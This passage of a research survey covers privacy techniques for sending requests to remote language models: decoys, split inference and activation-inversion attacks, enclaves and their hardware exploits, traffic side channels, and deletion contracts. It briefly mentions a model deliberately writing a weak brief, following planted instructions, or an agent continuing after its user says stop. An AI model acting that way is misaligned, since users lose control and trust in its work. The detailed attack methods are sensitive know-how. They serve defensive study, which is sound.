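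Some operations are also too complex to restate as a different problem whose answer can be reliably translated back. Even when a disguise works, it keeps the remote model from using its knowledge of the subject, just as deleting a name does. For example, a remote model might point out that some medical supplies expire soon, or that moving patients could be easier than moving stock, but it would have no reason to do so if the supplies were disguised as GPUs.

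### Decoy queries

The device can still hide a question about a particular drug among questions about other drugs. In a decoy system, it sends the real request together with false ones and throws away the answers to the false ones. *TrackMeNot* (2011) applied this idea earlier to web searches and considered an adversary who tries to filter out the false queries.

The decoy method in Wang and colleagues' test was PrivShield. Huang, Shen and colleagues designed it for household commands and described it in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025). A local model removes personal details from the command, rephrases it and writes several unrelated commands as decoys. The device shuffles them all and records which one is real. Huang, Shen and colleagues tested PrivShield with GPT-4 as the attacker, telling it that exactly one command was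 real and that people and machines tend to write differently. GPT-4 was worse at identifying the real command when there were more decoys and when a larger local model wrote them.

The answers stay good because the remote model still works on the real request, or something close to it. *GS-Chaff* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first makes sensitive details vaguer and then adds decoys in a similar style. With GPT-4o as the remote model, it answered 86.5% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 87.0% without protection.

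The drawback is that the provider can read the real request. A template in *PromptPET* (2026) asks the remote model to answer the same question once for "therapist" and once for "dentist". The provider doesn't know which answer the user wants, but it knows that the user may be looking for a therapist. Zhou, Wang and colleagues state that their method hides only which request is real, not the text.

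They tested it with two attacking models that knew about the decoys and a third that settled disagreements. This is a fairer test than one with an unsuspecting attacker. On legal questions, the attackers picked out the real request 22.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for random guessing. A second privacy score in the same paper is hard to believe. It is defined as the share of cases in which the attacker picks the wrong request, so it should be about 77.5%, but they report about 90%. They also report about 60% for a version with no decoys, where the attacker can't pick wrongly because the real request is the only one.

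An attacker that can't tell real requests from decoys by their wording may still be able to use what it knows about the customer. Suppose the provider sees five equally well-written requests from a public health authority, one real and four decoys, and it thinks the authority is 50 times as likely to ask about hospital supplies as about any of the other four topics. The chance that the supplies request is real is then 50/54, or about 93%, instead of the 20% it would be if all five topics were equally likely. Good decoys therefore have to be on topics the customer would plausibly ask about, as well as resemble the real request.

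*SharedRequest* (2026) points out that the cost of adding decoys grows in proportion to the number of requests, which makes using more of them expensive. The benefit may not grow as fast. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) studied an observer who sees only which websites an agent visits and tries to reconstruct the user's prompt. One decoy lowered the average rating of the reconstructions from 0.415 to 0.190, but five lowered it only to 0.175. These figures don't directly apply to a model provider, which sees the full text of every request.

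Repeated use is probably the most serious problem, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues did not test it. If the lawyer asks about the ferry engines on ten different days and the device invents new decoys each time, the ferry engines will be the only subject that recurs. The device could reuse the same decoys, but its small local model would then have to continue several imaginary lawsuits, each developing as plausibly as the real one.

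## Splitting one model between a device and a server

Rewritten requests, masked requests and decoys are all text that the provider can read. In split inference, the device and the server each run part of the same model, and the device sends numbers instead of text. The device doesn't have to delete anything from the request, and the answer is as good as the whole model would give. Privacy depends on how hard it is to turn the numbers back into text.

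### Who runs which layers

A language model looks up each token of its input in an embedding table, which lists a vector (a row of numbers) for every token in the model's vocabulary. In Mistral 7B, an open model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which Mistral 7B has 32. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs new vectors, called activations. After the last layer, an output step assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

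In split inference, the device holds the embedding table and the first k layers. It turns the lawyer's request into activations and sends them to the server, which runs the remaining layers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, study a protocol in which the server holds the last layer, chooses each new token and returns the text. The server can then read the whole answer, however well the activations hide the request. If the lawyer asks for a letter offering to settle at $400,000, that figure appears in the text the server generates. The device can instead keep the last few layers too, so that the server returns activations and the device chooses each token. In both designs, each new token has to pass through the device's layers before the model can produce the next one, so every token requires a trip over the network.

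The device also needs a working copy of its share of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Closed providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally release any, so for now a lawyer who wants a closed frontier model can't use this method. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) therefore describes split inference as a technique for open-weight models. Fan and colleagues suggest that it could suit providers who want to protect their property, since most of the model stays on the server, but they tested only public models.

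### Recovering words from the embedding layer

Suppose the device does only the table lookup and sends the resulting vectors to the server. The server has the same table, so it can find the word that matches each vector. The table below shows this for a model with three words and two numbers per vector.

| Word | Vector | Distance from (0.8, 0.3) | Distance from (0.3, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| settle | (1, 0) | 0.36 | 0.92 |
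| sue | (0, 1) | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| wait | (−1, −1) | 2.22 | 2.06 |

If the server receives (1, 0), it can identify the word as "settle". If the device adds some noise and sends (0.8, 0.3), "settle" is still the closest word. With more noise, the device might send (0.3, 0.6), which the server would wrongly match to "sue". Noise can never cause a wrong match if it moves a vector by less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour. For "settle", that limit is 0.71.

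*Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the attack. If v is the vector received and w₁, w₂, … are the rows of the table, the server guesses the token k that minimises ‖w_k − v‖. A computer can check all of Mistral 7B's roughly 32,000 tokens almost instantly.

### Working backwards through the layers

After a few layers, an attacker can no longer look up each vector in a table, because the vector for "settle" now depends on the words before it. An attacker who has the weights can still guess a text, run it through the first k layers and compare the result with the activations the device sent. Trying every text is infeasible, since ten tokens can form about 10⁴⁵ combinations.

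However, most language models read from left to right, so the first activation depends only on the first token. The attacker can find that token in at most 32,000 tries, keep it, and then search for the second. Ten tokens take at most 320,000 tries. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this idea, called SipIt, which uses a mathematical shortcut to choose which tokens to try first. SipIt exactly recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts in a test on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also made no errors on compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

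The errors in less exact attacks do little to protect sensitive text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts perfectly from GPT-2's last layer. Most of their method's mistakes were on common function words, and it almost always recovered names and other content words correctly. Their attacker can also detect mistakes, because a wrong token sharply increases the mismatch with the observed activations.

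### What the injectivity theorem implies

Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that this kind of language model is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different activations. Their proof takes any two prompts and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only for a vanishingly thin set of them. At least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations, so the function can't be zero for all weights. Random starting weights fall outside the thin set with probability one, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it.

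The theorem shows that the layers preserve the information in the text, but not that every attacker can recover it. SipIt needs the weights of the device's layers and the activations for every token. A split-inference server always has the activations and usually has the weights. An attacker with only the last token's activation would face a much harder problem, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave open.

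The theorem also sets no minimum distance between the activations of two prompts, so in principle they could differ only in a digit that computers round away, though this seems rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none with identical activations. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no identical pairs in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and only a few at 4 bits. Rounding is therefore a poor defence, although the most similar prompts did become harder to tell apart as they grew longer.

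Random noise makes the same prompt produce different activations each time, so the theorem no longer applies. But Nikolaou and colleagues show that SipIt still works if the noise on each token is less than half the smallest gap between any two candidates. This is the same limit as in the three-word example.

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that data-protection law should treat them as the user's text. No court appears to have ruled on this, but a lawyer should be wary of claiming to have uploaded only numbers. The defendant in the Kansas case lost with a similar argument about folder access.

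### ActInv

Running more layers on the device is not enough on its own to keep a prompt private. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token-matching F1 of 87%.

Fan and colleagues found that a simpler attack, ActInv, does very well against the shallow splits that a weak device could afford. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that knows all the weights. ActInv works as follows:

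1. It starts with a random vector for each token of the unknown prompt.
2. It runs these vectors through the device's layers and measures how far the result is from the real activations.
3. It adjusts all the vectors at once to reduce the difference, and repeats this 2,000 times.
4. It replaces each vector with the nearest token in the embedding table.

Fan and colleagues tested ActInv with five layers on the device, using general questions that averaged 36 tokens and medical consultations that averaged 112. It recovered 98% to 100% of the tokens from six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and 92% to 99% from four Falcon3 models. The larger Falcon3 models leaked more.

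The attack took about seven minutes per prompt on an 8-billion-parameter model, using one RTX 4090 graphics card. At an early 2026 rental price of $0.59 an hour, that is about seven cents per prompt. A provider would be unlikely to spend this on every request, but the cost would not deter anyone interested in a particular lawsuit.

The next table shows how recovery from the smallest Qwen3 model changed with the number of layers on the device. The device also set half the activation values to zero before sending them.

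| Layers on the device | Tokens recovered, general questions | Tokens recovered, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 85.5% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 77.1% | 85.2% |
| 7 | 69.8% | 75.8% |

Depth alone protects less than these figures suggest. At five layers, ActInv recovered 98.5% of the tokens in general questions when the device sent all the values, compared with 85.5% here. Medical questions were easier to recover at every depth. Fan and colleagues explain that specialised terms have few close neighbours in the embedding table, so an attacker needs less precision to recover them. If that is right, the words most likely to be sensitive are also the least protected.

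### PriPert and its cost

Fan and colleagues tested two common defences, adding random noise to the activations and zeroing the smallest values. They then designed their own, PriPert, after measuring how much each layer magnifies a small error when an attacker works backwards through it. Some layers magnified errors several-fold, while others shrank them. The model's non-linear parts mostly shrank them, although one might expect these parts to be hard to reverse. Removing them would remove a weak point, but without them the model produced only meaningless characters.

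The effect of a disturbance also depended on its direction. One Qwen3 layer multiplied a well-aimed disturbance by 2.4 and a random one by about 0.9. PriPert uses this by choosing which values to zero so as to mislead the attacker as much as possible.

The table below shows results for the smallest Qwen3 model on general questions. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and the quality column gives the average.

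| Defence | Setting | Tokens recovered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.01 | 98.3% | 3.07 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 86.8% | 2.64 |
| Random noise | 1 | 2.9% | 0.54 |
| Zeroing the smallest values | 50% | 85.5% | 2.36 |
| Zeroing the smallest values | 90% | 22.6% | 1.62 |
| PriPert | 10% of values zeroed | 79.7% | 3.22 |
| PriPert | 50% | 30.7% | 2.92 |
| PriPert | 90% | 2.4% | 2.34 |

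Random noise strong enough to stop the attack also ruined the answers. PriPert balances privacy and answer quality much better, but the exact loss in quality is hard to determine because Fan and colleagues do not give a score for an undefended model. The average score also obscures a drop in completeness, which fell from 2.20 to 1.48 between the 10% and 50% settings, while style hardly changed. A lawyer could easily mistake a fluent but incomplete answer for a good one.

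Other models lost more quality. On Qwen3-30B, going from 10% to 50% lowered the accuracy score from 3.85 to 2.82, and the attacker still recovered 41% of the tokens. Falcon3-1B's average quality halved, from 2.38 to 1.19, and the attacker recovered 46% of the tokens. Losing about a quarter of the accuracy score is a serious drawback on the larger model, since a user would only split a model to get better answers than a small one can give.

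PriPert's privacy figures may also be too optimistic, because ActInv does not fully exploit knowledge of the defence. It compares activations by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors. This only partly ignores zeroed values, although Fan and colleagues argue that it ignores them. Suppose the true activations are (3, 2) and the device sends (3, 0). The true input then scores 0.83 out of 1, and the attack will rank a wrong input that produces (3, 0) above it. An attacker who compared only the values that were not zeroed would give the true input a perfect score.

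Fan and colleagues also state a theorem that a large enough disturbance always stops the server from finding the true token by nearest neighbour. The three-word example contradicts it. Moving "settle" from (1, 0) to (2, −1) shifts it by 1.41, twice the 0.71 limit, but "settle" is still the closest word to the new point because the shift was away from the other two.

PriPert takes 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on an RTX 4090, compared with 1.0 second for simple zeroing, and would take longer on a phone. Applying it only to sensitive words cuts the time to 1.2 seconds, but the protection then depends on a detector finding those words.

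### Split inference over the internet

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a working system that splits a model between a home graphics card and a rented cloud server. With Mistral 7B, the local card keeps the embedding table, the first two layers, the last two layers and the output step. The server runs the 28 layers in between. About 8 kilobytes cross the network in each direction for every token.

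At a network delay of about 80 milliseconds, the system produced about 8 tokens per second, and the network took up 64% of the time. Cunningham sped this up by guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses in a single trip. Each trip then yielded about 1.2 tokens on average, which raised the speed to about 9 tokens per second. A figure of 13 to 17 tokens per second from another cloud company is hard to explain, because Cunningham's timing formula predicts about 9 at a similar delay.

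The same card could run Mistral 7B by itself at about 39 tokens per second without disclosing anything. Splitting a model makes sense only if the model is too big for the device. Cunningham also ran a 12-billion-parameter model at nearly the same speed, and gives an untested estimate of 8 to 9 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model, which would need about 9 gigabytes of local memory.

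To measure privacy, Cunningham trained a small network to predict each token from its activation. It was right 59% of the time with two layers on the device before the cut, 44% with four, 45% with six and 35% with eight. The results varied by about 10 points between runs. They are a lower bound on the risk, as Cunningham says, because the network was trained on only about 880 examples and processed each token in isolation. ActInv, which used the model's weights, recovered over 90% of tokens through five layers.

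The privacy claim therefore depends on the server not having the weights of the local layers. For Mistral 7B as published, the server can download them. It could then run the last two layers on its own output and read the answer without an attack. A provider that supplied the device's share of its own closed model would also have those weights.

Cunningham proposes that each organisation retrain its local layers and keep the new weights secret. Nobody has shown that this works, and Dong and colleagues give reason for doubt. They attacked models whose weights they didn't have by identifying the public model from which the target was derived and building a substitute. If retraining changes the local layers only slightly, an attacker may still be able to identify most words using the public weights. Larger changes would be safer, but the server's layers might no longer process the local layers'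 output correctly.

### Adding noise to the activations

Noise gives some protection even if the server has all the weights. In Split-and-Denoise, an early system of this kind, the device runs only the model's embedding table and adds noise to each vector under metric differential privacy, the relaxed guarantee that Preempt uses for ages and salaries. The server returns a vector that summarises the text, and a small model on the device corrects it. Mai and colleagues put this step on the device because the device has the exact noise values. A server that could remove the noise itself could probably also recover the text.

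Mai and colleagues tested this on tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by only 4% to 5% on average, but the system scored just 0.54 to 0.69 on another measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. The researchers left text generation to future work because an error in one word affects all the words after it.

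*Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to text generation with a system called DEL. The device compresses each vector to 1/32 of its length and randomly rounds the remaining numbers to a few fixed levels. The server expands the vectors and puts a set of trained vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of them to reduce the effect of the noise on the model's output.

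The table shows how closely DEL's continuations of Wikipedia text matched the real ones in meaning. The attack is the nearest-neighbour lookup.

| Tokens recovered by the attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.562 | 0.606 |
| 10% | 0.720 | 0.769 |
| 20% | 0.783 | 0.811 |
| No protection | 0.773 | 0.803 |

At the strictest setting, the 72-billion-parameter model did worse than a local 1.3-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.695. When the attack recovered 10% of the tokens, the larger model only matched an old local 7-billion-parameter model, at 0.772. A user whose laptop can run that 7-billion-parameter model would therefore gain from the server only by letting the attack recover more than 10% of the tokens. Gu and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier system that sends noisy words to a remote model and has a local model repair the reply. The system scored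 about the same as the local model alone, so the remote model added almost nothing.

DEL's formal guarantee is very weak at the settings Gu and colleagues report. Its parameter μ describes how easily an observer could tell two possible inputs apart. At μ = 1, an observer choosing between two equally likely inputs could be right at most 69% of the time. The reported values range from 20 to 60, and even at 20 the guarantee would allow the observer to be right practically every time. The noise at μ = 20 was already very harmful, with a standard measure of prediction error at 196, compared with 13 at μ = 60.

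The low recovery rates also don't measure what the server's operator can learn from the answer. In DEL, the server generates the text, so the operator can read it, and a coherent answer depends on much of the request's meaning. The operator might recover few of the lawyer's exact words and still learn that the client wants to settle.

Noise would do less harm if the trusted side could remove it after the server's calculation. For simple multiplications, the trusted side can work out what the noise contributed and subtract it. *SpliTEE* (2026) uses this method between a hardware enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, and a faster graphics chip outside it. Without the noise, an attacker could reconstruct almost 80% of the prompt from what the chip receives. But the enclave can add only so much noise, because rounding errors left after the subtraction build up and can make the answers worse.

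## Making the remote machine trustworthy instead

Masking, noise and disguise all keep the remote model from using some of what the user knows. The alternative is to send the whole request and use hardware, encryption or a contract to limit what the recipient can do with it.

### Running the model in an enclave

Confidential computing extends the hardware enclave to a whole server. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the company that owns the machine can't read what is inside, even though it controls the rest of the software. In May 2025, Stanford's Hazy Research group released a prototype that uses an enclave for private chat with a language model. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe four steps:

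1. The user's device creates a fresh pair of keys for the session and exchanges public keys with the enclave. Both sides can then compute the same secret key, but an eavesdropper can't.
2. The device requests an attestation, which is a report that the server signs with keys the manufacturers burned into its chips. It shows that the processor and the graphics chip are genuine and running in confidential mode. It also contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software the machine started with, which the device compares with a published one.
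3. The device encrypts the request and numbers each message so that nobody can replay an old one.
4. The enclave decrypts the request, runs the model on the ordinary text and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

The answers should be as good as they would be without the enclave, because the model reads the full request. The user doesn't need any of the model's weights, so a provider could offer a closed model this way, which is difficult with split inference.

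Most of the extra time comes from encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the graphics chip. Larger models spend longer calculating between exchanges, so encryption slows them proportionally less. Averaged over different loads, the enclave reduced the number of queries served per second by 22% for a model with three billion parameters and by 0.3% for one with 32 billion. Checking the attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

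Biderman and colleagues conclude that the overhead is negligible above ten billion parameters, but the only model they timed above that size had 32 billion. The overhead also rose considerably when the server handled 32 or more requests at once. They consider such loads unusual for chat, though a provider might prefer them to keep expensive chips busy. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, cites an overhead of 4% to 8% for the same NVIDIA chip, the H100, and notes that few tests have covered models with 405 billion parameters or more. Models that large must be split across many chips, so their overhead could be quite different.

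The prototype also did not achieve its aim of removing the need to trust the cloud company. It ran on Microsoft's Azure, which uses closed-source virtual-machine software, so users still had to trust Microsoft.

### What attestation proves

Attestation proves which chips a server has and which software it started with, but not that the software is harmless. If the published program saved a copy of every prompt, its hash would still match the published hash. Someone has to read the source code for behavior like this and confirm that the code produces the program with that hash. Most lawyers couldn't do this themselves and would rely on outside reviewers.

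Attestation also provides no evidence about how the model behaves. A model in a perfectly sealed enclave can still follow an instruction planted in the other side's documents or write a weak brief on purpose.

A valid report can come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection so that the user's device checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The attack works because the check covers a server's software but not its location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Systems affected by the attack include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

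### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple routes AI requests by difficulty, sending those too complex for the models on its devices to remote servers of this kind, called Private Cloud Compute. If these servers were as private as the phone itself, the phone wouldn't need a gate to filter requests by sensitivity.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the system to Google Cloud in 2026, using Intel processors with TDX (Intel's technology for protecting virtual machines), NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip. The Google Cloud servers handle the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use.

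Apple sets the same five requirements for both versions. The servers must keep nothing after answering, and technical controls must enforce the privacy rules. Administrators must have no special access to a running server, attackers must not be able to single out a particular user, and outside researchers must be able to verify Apple's claims.

On Google Cloud, Apple adds two measures against tampered hardware. It keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, it also bases attestation on at least two sources of trust from independent vendors, so forging one company's signature shouldn't be enough to pass.

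Apple publishes the software for inspection and offers researchers access to live servers. The user still has to trust Apple, because it decides which server software its devices will accept. Apple also said that the Google Cloud version would gain its full protections gradually over a summer preview period. The system runs Apple's own models, so the lawyer can't use it for an outside frontier model such as Claude.

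NVIDIA says that, with its technology, "not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations. Attacks published since autumn 2025 show that this isn't true of all enclaves.

### Attacks on enclaves

The cheapest physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. It records only encrypted data, but Intel's encryption is deterministic, so the same data produces the same encrypted output each time. By matching these repetitions, they recovered a key that Intel machines use to sign attestations. The server they attacked had a fully up-to-date security status.

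With the key, they could sign a false report for any computer. They also reused an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine and passed the check while running a language-model application with no enclave. In the same situation, the lawyer's device would receive a report that passed the check and send the client's file to an ordinary server.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited a different weakness with parts costing $159. The processor cannot check whether the encrypted data it reads from memory is current. Their interposer silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads old data as current. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave a backdoored machine the fingerprint of a legitimate one, and Intel's own firmware reported the false fingerprint as genuine.

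Both attacks require physical access to the server and control of its software, but DDRop needs only one short visit to install the board. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that data-centre staff could install it, someone could tamper with the hardware in transit, or law enforcement could compel access. The last possibility matters to a lawyer who chose an enclave out of concern that a court might order the provider to hand over data.

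Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. *TDXRay* (2026) shows how the company running an Intel server could recover users' prompts while the memory stayed encrypted. Before a model can read a prompt, software splits it into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table. The company can't read the table's contents, but it can detect which parts of memory the software uses. *OTRO* (2026) explains that the attacker first sends known prompts to learn where each entry is, and can then reconstruct other people's prompts from the pattern of lookups. The reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the originals.

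One remedy is oblivious memory, which makes the pattern of lookups independent of the text. In principle, the user's device could also split the text into tokens itself, but the server would still have to look up a vector for each token, and that lookup might need the same protection.

AMD's SEV-SNP, which the Stanford prototype uses, has also had several weaknesses that attackers can exploit without physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious host misdirects memory traffic while the machine is starting. *Mior* (2026) presents a variant in which the security processor writes to a device the attacker controls and so never properly sets up the memory protections. *SKYFALL* describes how to read private data left in the processor's cache.

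The table lists these attacks and two others, StackWarp and Battering RAM. KU Leuven (2025) announced Battering RAM, which works only on an older type of memory. The host software is the program that runs the server's virtual machines.

| Attack | Made public | Access needed | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical | Interfere with encrypted memory on older servers |
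| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, and control of the operating system | Forge attestations |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host software | Run code inside an AMD enclave |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host software | Read and change AMD enclave data, forge attestations |
| TDXRay | May 2026 | Control of the host software | Recover prompts on Intel servers |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical, and control of the host software | Forge attestations and read private memory on Intel servers |
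| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the host software and BIOS | Read and change AMD enclave data, forge attestations |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the host software | Read AMD enclave data |

Intel and AMD do not plan to stop the physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD will provide no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't fix the encryption in current processors. AMD's *TDXRay* also classes that attack's techniques as known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code that leaks less.

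AMD has treated the other software attacks as flaws to fix. It rated StackWarp as low severity and told SecurityWeek that server patches had been available since July 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD planned to send server makers platform firmware for Skyfall in November 2026 and for Mior in December 2026. Some servers may therefore still be vulnerable.

The chip makers' position on physical attacks is consistent, but it requires the user to trust whoever keeps the machine, who is often the person the enclave was supposed to guard against. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings, which is similar to Apple's ledger. Apple also says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop side-channel attacks such as TDXRay, and that it subjects the host software to the same inspection as the rest.

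Even an imperfect enclave makes abuse harder. A provider without one can easily read, search or train on stored prompts, but a provider using a patched enclave would have to attack its own servers to do so. The lawyer might reasonably accept that risk for a routine contract dispute but refuse it in a case against the provider itself.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An enclave does not hide the size or timing of the messages that enter and leave it. Chatbots usually stream their answers a few tokens at a time, so someone watching the office network sees encrypted packets whose lengths and intervals depend partly on the answer.

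In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering from this traffic alone. Across 28 models, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall. In a harder test, where only one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic, the attacker could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations for many models, with no false alarms. An eavesdropper would miss most of the lawyer's chats on a sensitive topic but could be fairly sure about the ones it caught.

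Providers can add random padding, group several tokens into one packet or insert dummy packets. Each of these defences reduced the attack's accuracy in McDonald and Bar Or's tests, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random text of varying length to streamed replies. Waiting for the complete answer would hide the timing of individual tokens, but not the answer's total length.

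### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption would let the server process the lawyer's request without decrypting it. Only the lawyer's device would have the key, so neither a faulty chip nor a court order to the provider could reveal the text.

Running a model on encrypted data is still far too slow for this purpose. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) took 10.43 minutes on one graphics chip to run BERT-base on a single encrypted input. BERT-base is a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters, and the task was to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. The same chip could do this on unencrypted text in a small fraction of a second.

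Writing a brief would be much harder, because the server would have to run a far larger model, and run it again for every new token. Biderman and colleagues chose an enclave partly because methods of this kind are several orders of magnitude slower.

### Promises to delete

Many businesses rely instead on a contract for zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing them, and that its staff will not read them. It also promises not to train on business data unless the customer agrees.

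A zero-retention agreement might help a customer in court, because the part of the Heppner ruling that relied on Anthropic's privacy policy would carry less weight. The rest of the ruling could still apply.

OpenAI's zero-retention terms have exceptions. The company keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them. Some features can store data even for customers with zero retention, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for it. A law firm therefore has to check the terms for each model and feature it uses.

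Anthropic made a much larger exception in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* requires the company to keep all prompts to its most capable models, and their outputs, for 30 days for safety purposes. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their chats, but businesses that had negotiated zero retention lost it for these models. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an adviser who saw an "almost allergic reaction" from many companies. Some have turned to open models they can run themselves.

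OpenAI assured customers in its August announcement that it would keep offering zero retention, but it accepted part of the case for looking at past conversations. Some misuse by customers and some misbehaviour by the model are visible only across several requests. For example, attackers may spread their work over many accounts, or an agent may carry on after its user tells it to stop.

In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, software examines related conversations together and reports only the type and severity of a problem. The conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

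Anthropic then moved in the same direction, and the two companies' policies are now closer than their public dispute suggested. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported in September that Anthropic would run automated monitoring on customers' clouds. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that business customers have been able to keep prompts and responses on their own servers since late November.

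If the law firm stores the text, it must secure a log of its prompts, which an opponent might demand in a lawsuit. An attested enclave whose software outsiders had inspected could provide some evidence that the provider deletes everything else, so the two protections work better together.

### Which distrust each measure addresses

None of these measures makes the model itself trustworthy, as the table shows.

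| Measure | Distrust of the provider | Distrust of outsiders | Distrust of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested enclave | Strong protection, unless the operator attacks the machine | Helps against data theft, but not planted instructions | None |
| Padded traffic | None | Helps against eavesdroppers on the network | None |
| Homomorphic encryption | Very strong, but too slow | Prevents theft of readable text from the server, but does not stop planted instructions | None |
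| Zero data retention | Depends on the provider keeping its promise | Leaves less to steal | None, and may hide misbehaviour |

Privacy can even make misbehaviour harder to detect, because staff at the provider won't notice that an agent ignored its user's instructions if they can't read the conversation. OpenAI's automated signals are meant to detect such cases instead, but the lawyer would still have to decide what the model may do with the file and whether to act on its reply.

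## Access labels and what comes back from the stronger model

A gate checks one request before it leaves. But over a longer task, the local side copies, summarises and combines what it has read, and any later message could leak some of it. Information-flow control is an older security technique for this problem. Software labels every piece of data, applies the same label to anything derived from it, and allows a transfer only if the recipient is cleared for that label.

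### How labels combine

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), each piece of data belongs to a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. Anything computed from data in A and B belongs to their join, the lowest class into which both may flow. The classes form a lattice, so every two of them have a join.

The military levels from unclassified to top secret form a simple lattice, where the join of two levels is the higher one. In other lattices, a join can be stricter than either label it combines. In Denning's example, medical records may flow only to places cleared for medical data, and a combination of medical and financial records may flow only to places cleared for both.

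Systems for language models usually track two labels. The confidentiality label records who may read the data, and the integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or changed it. "Untrusted" data, in this literature, means data that might contain planted instructions. Suppose a company's agent summarises a public web page about pay in the industry together with the company's private salary file:

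| Data | Who may read it | Could an outsider have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone | Yes |
| Salary file | The finance director and the personnel manager | No |
| Summary of both | The finance director and the personnel manager | Yes, in part |

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) let people read combined data only if they may read every source. Suppose an agent summarizes salary records and a web page, and only two people may read both. The provider of a remote model isn't one of them, so the agent may not send the summary there. This applies even if the summary contains no salaries, because the software can't tell which source affected which sentence. The web page's author may also have influenced the summary, so the agent shouldn't change anyone's pay because of it without approval.

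The Bell–LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the research organisation MITRE, sets two rules for a program with a fixed clearance. As Denning describes them, the program may read data only if information is allowed to flow from the data's class to the program's clearance, and may write to a place only if information is allowed to flow from that clearance to the place's class. People often shorten these rules to "no read up, no write down".

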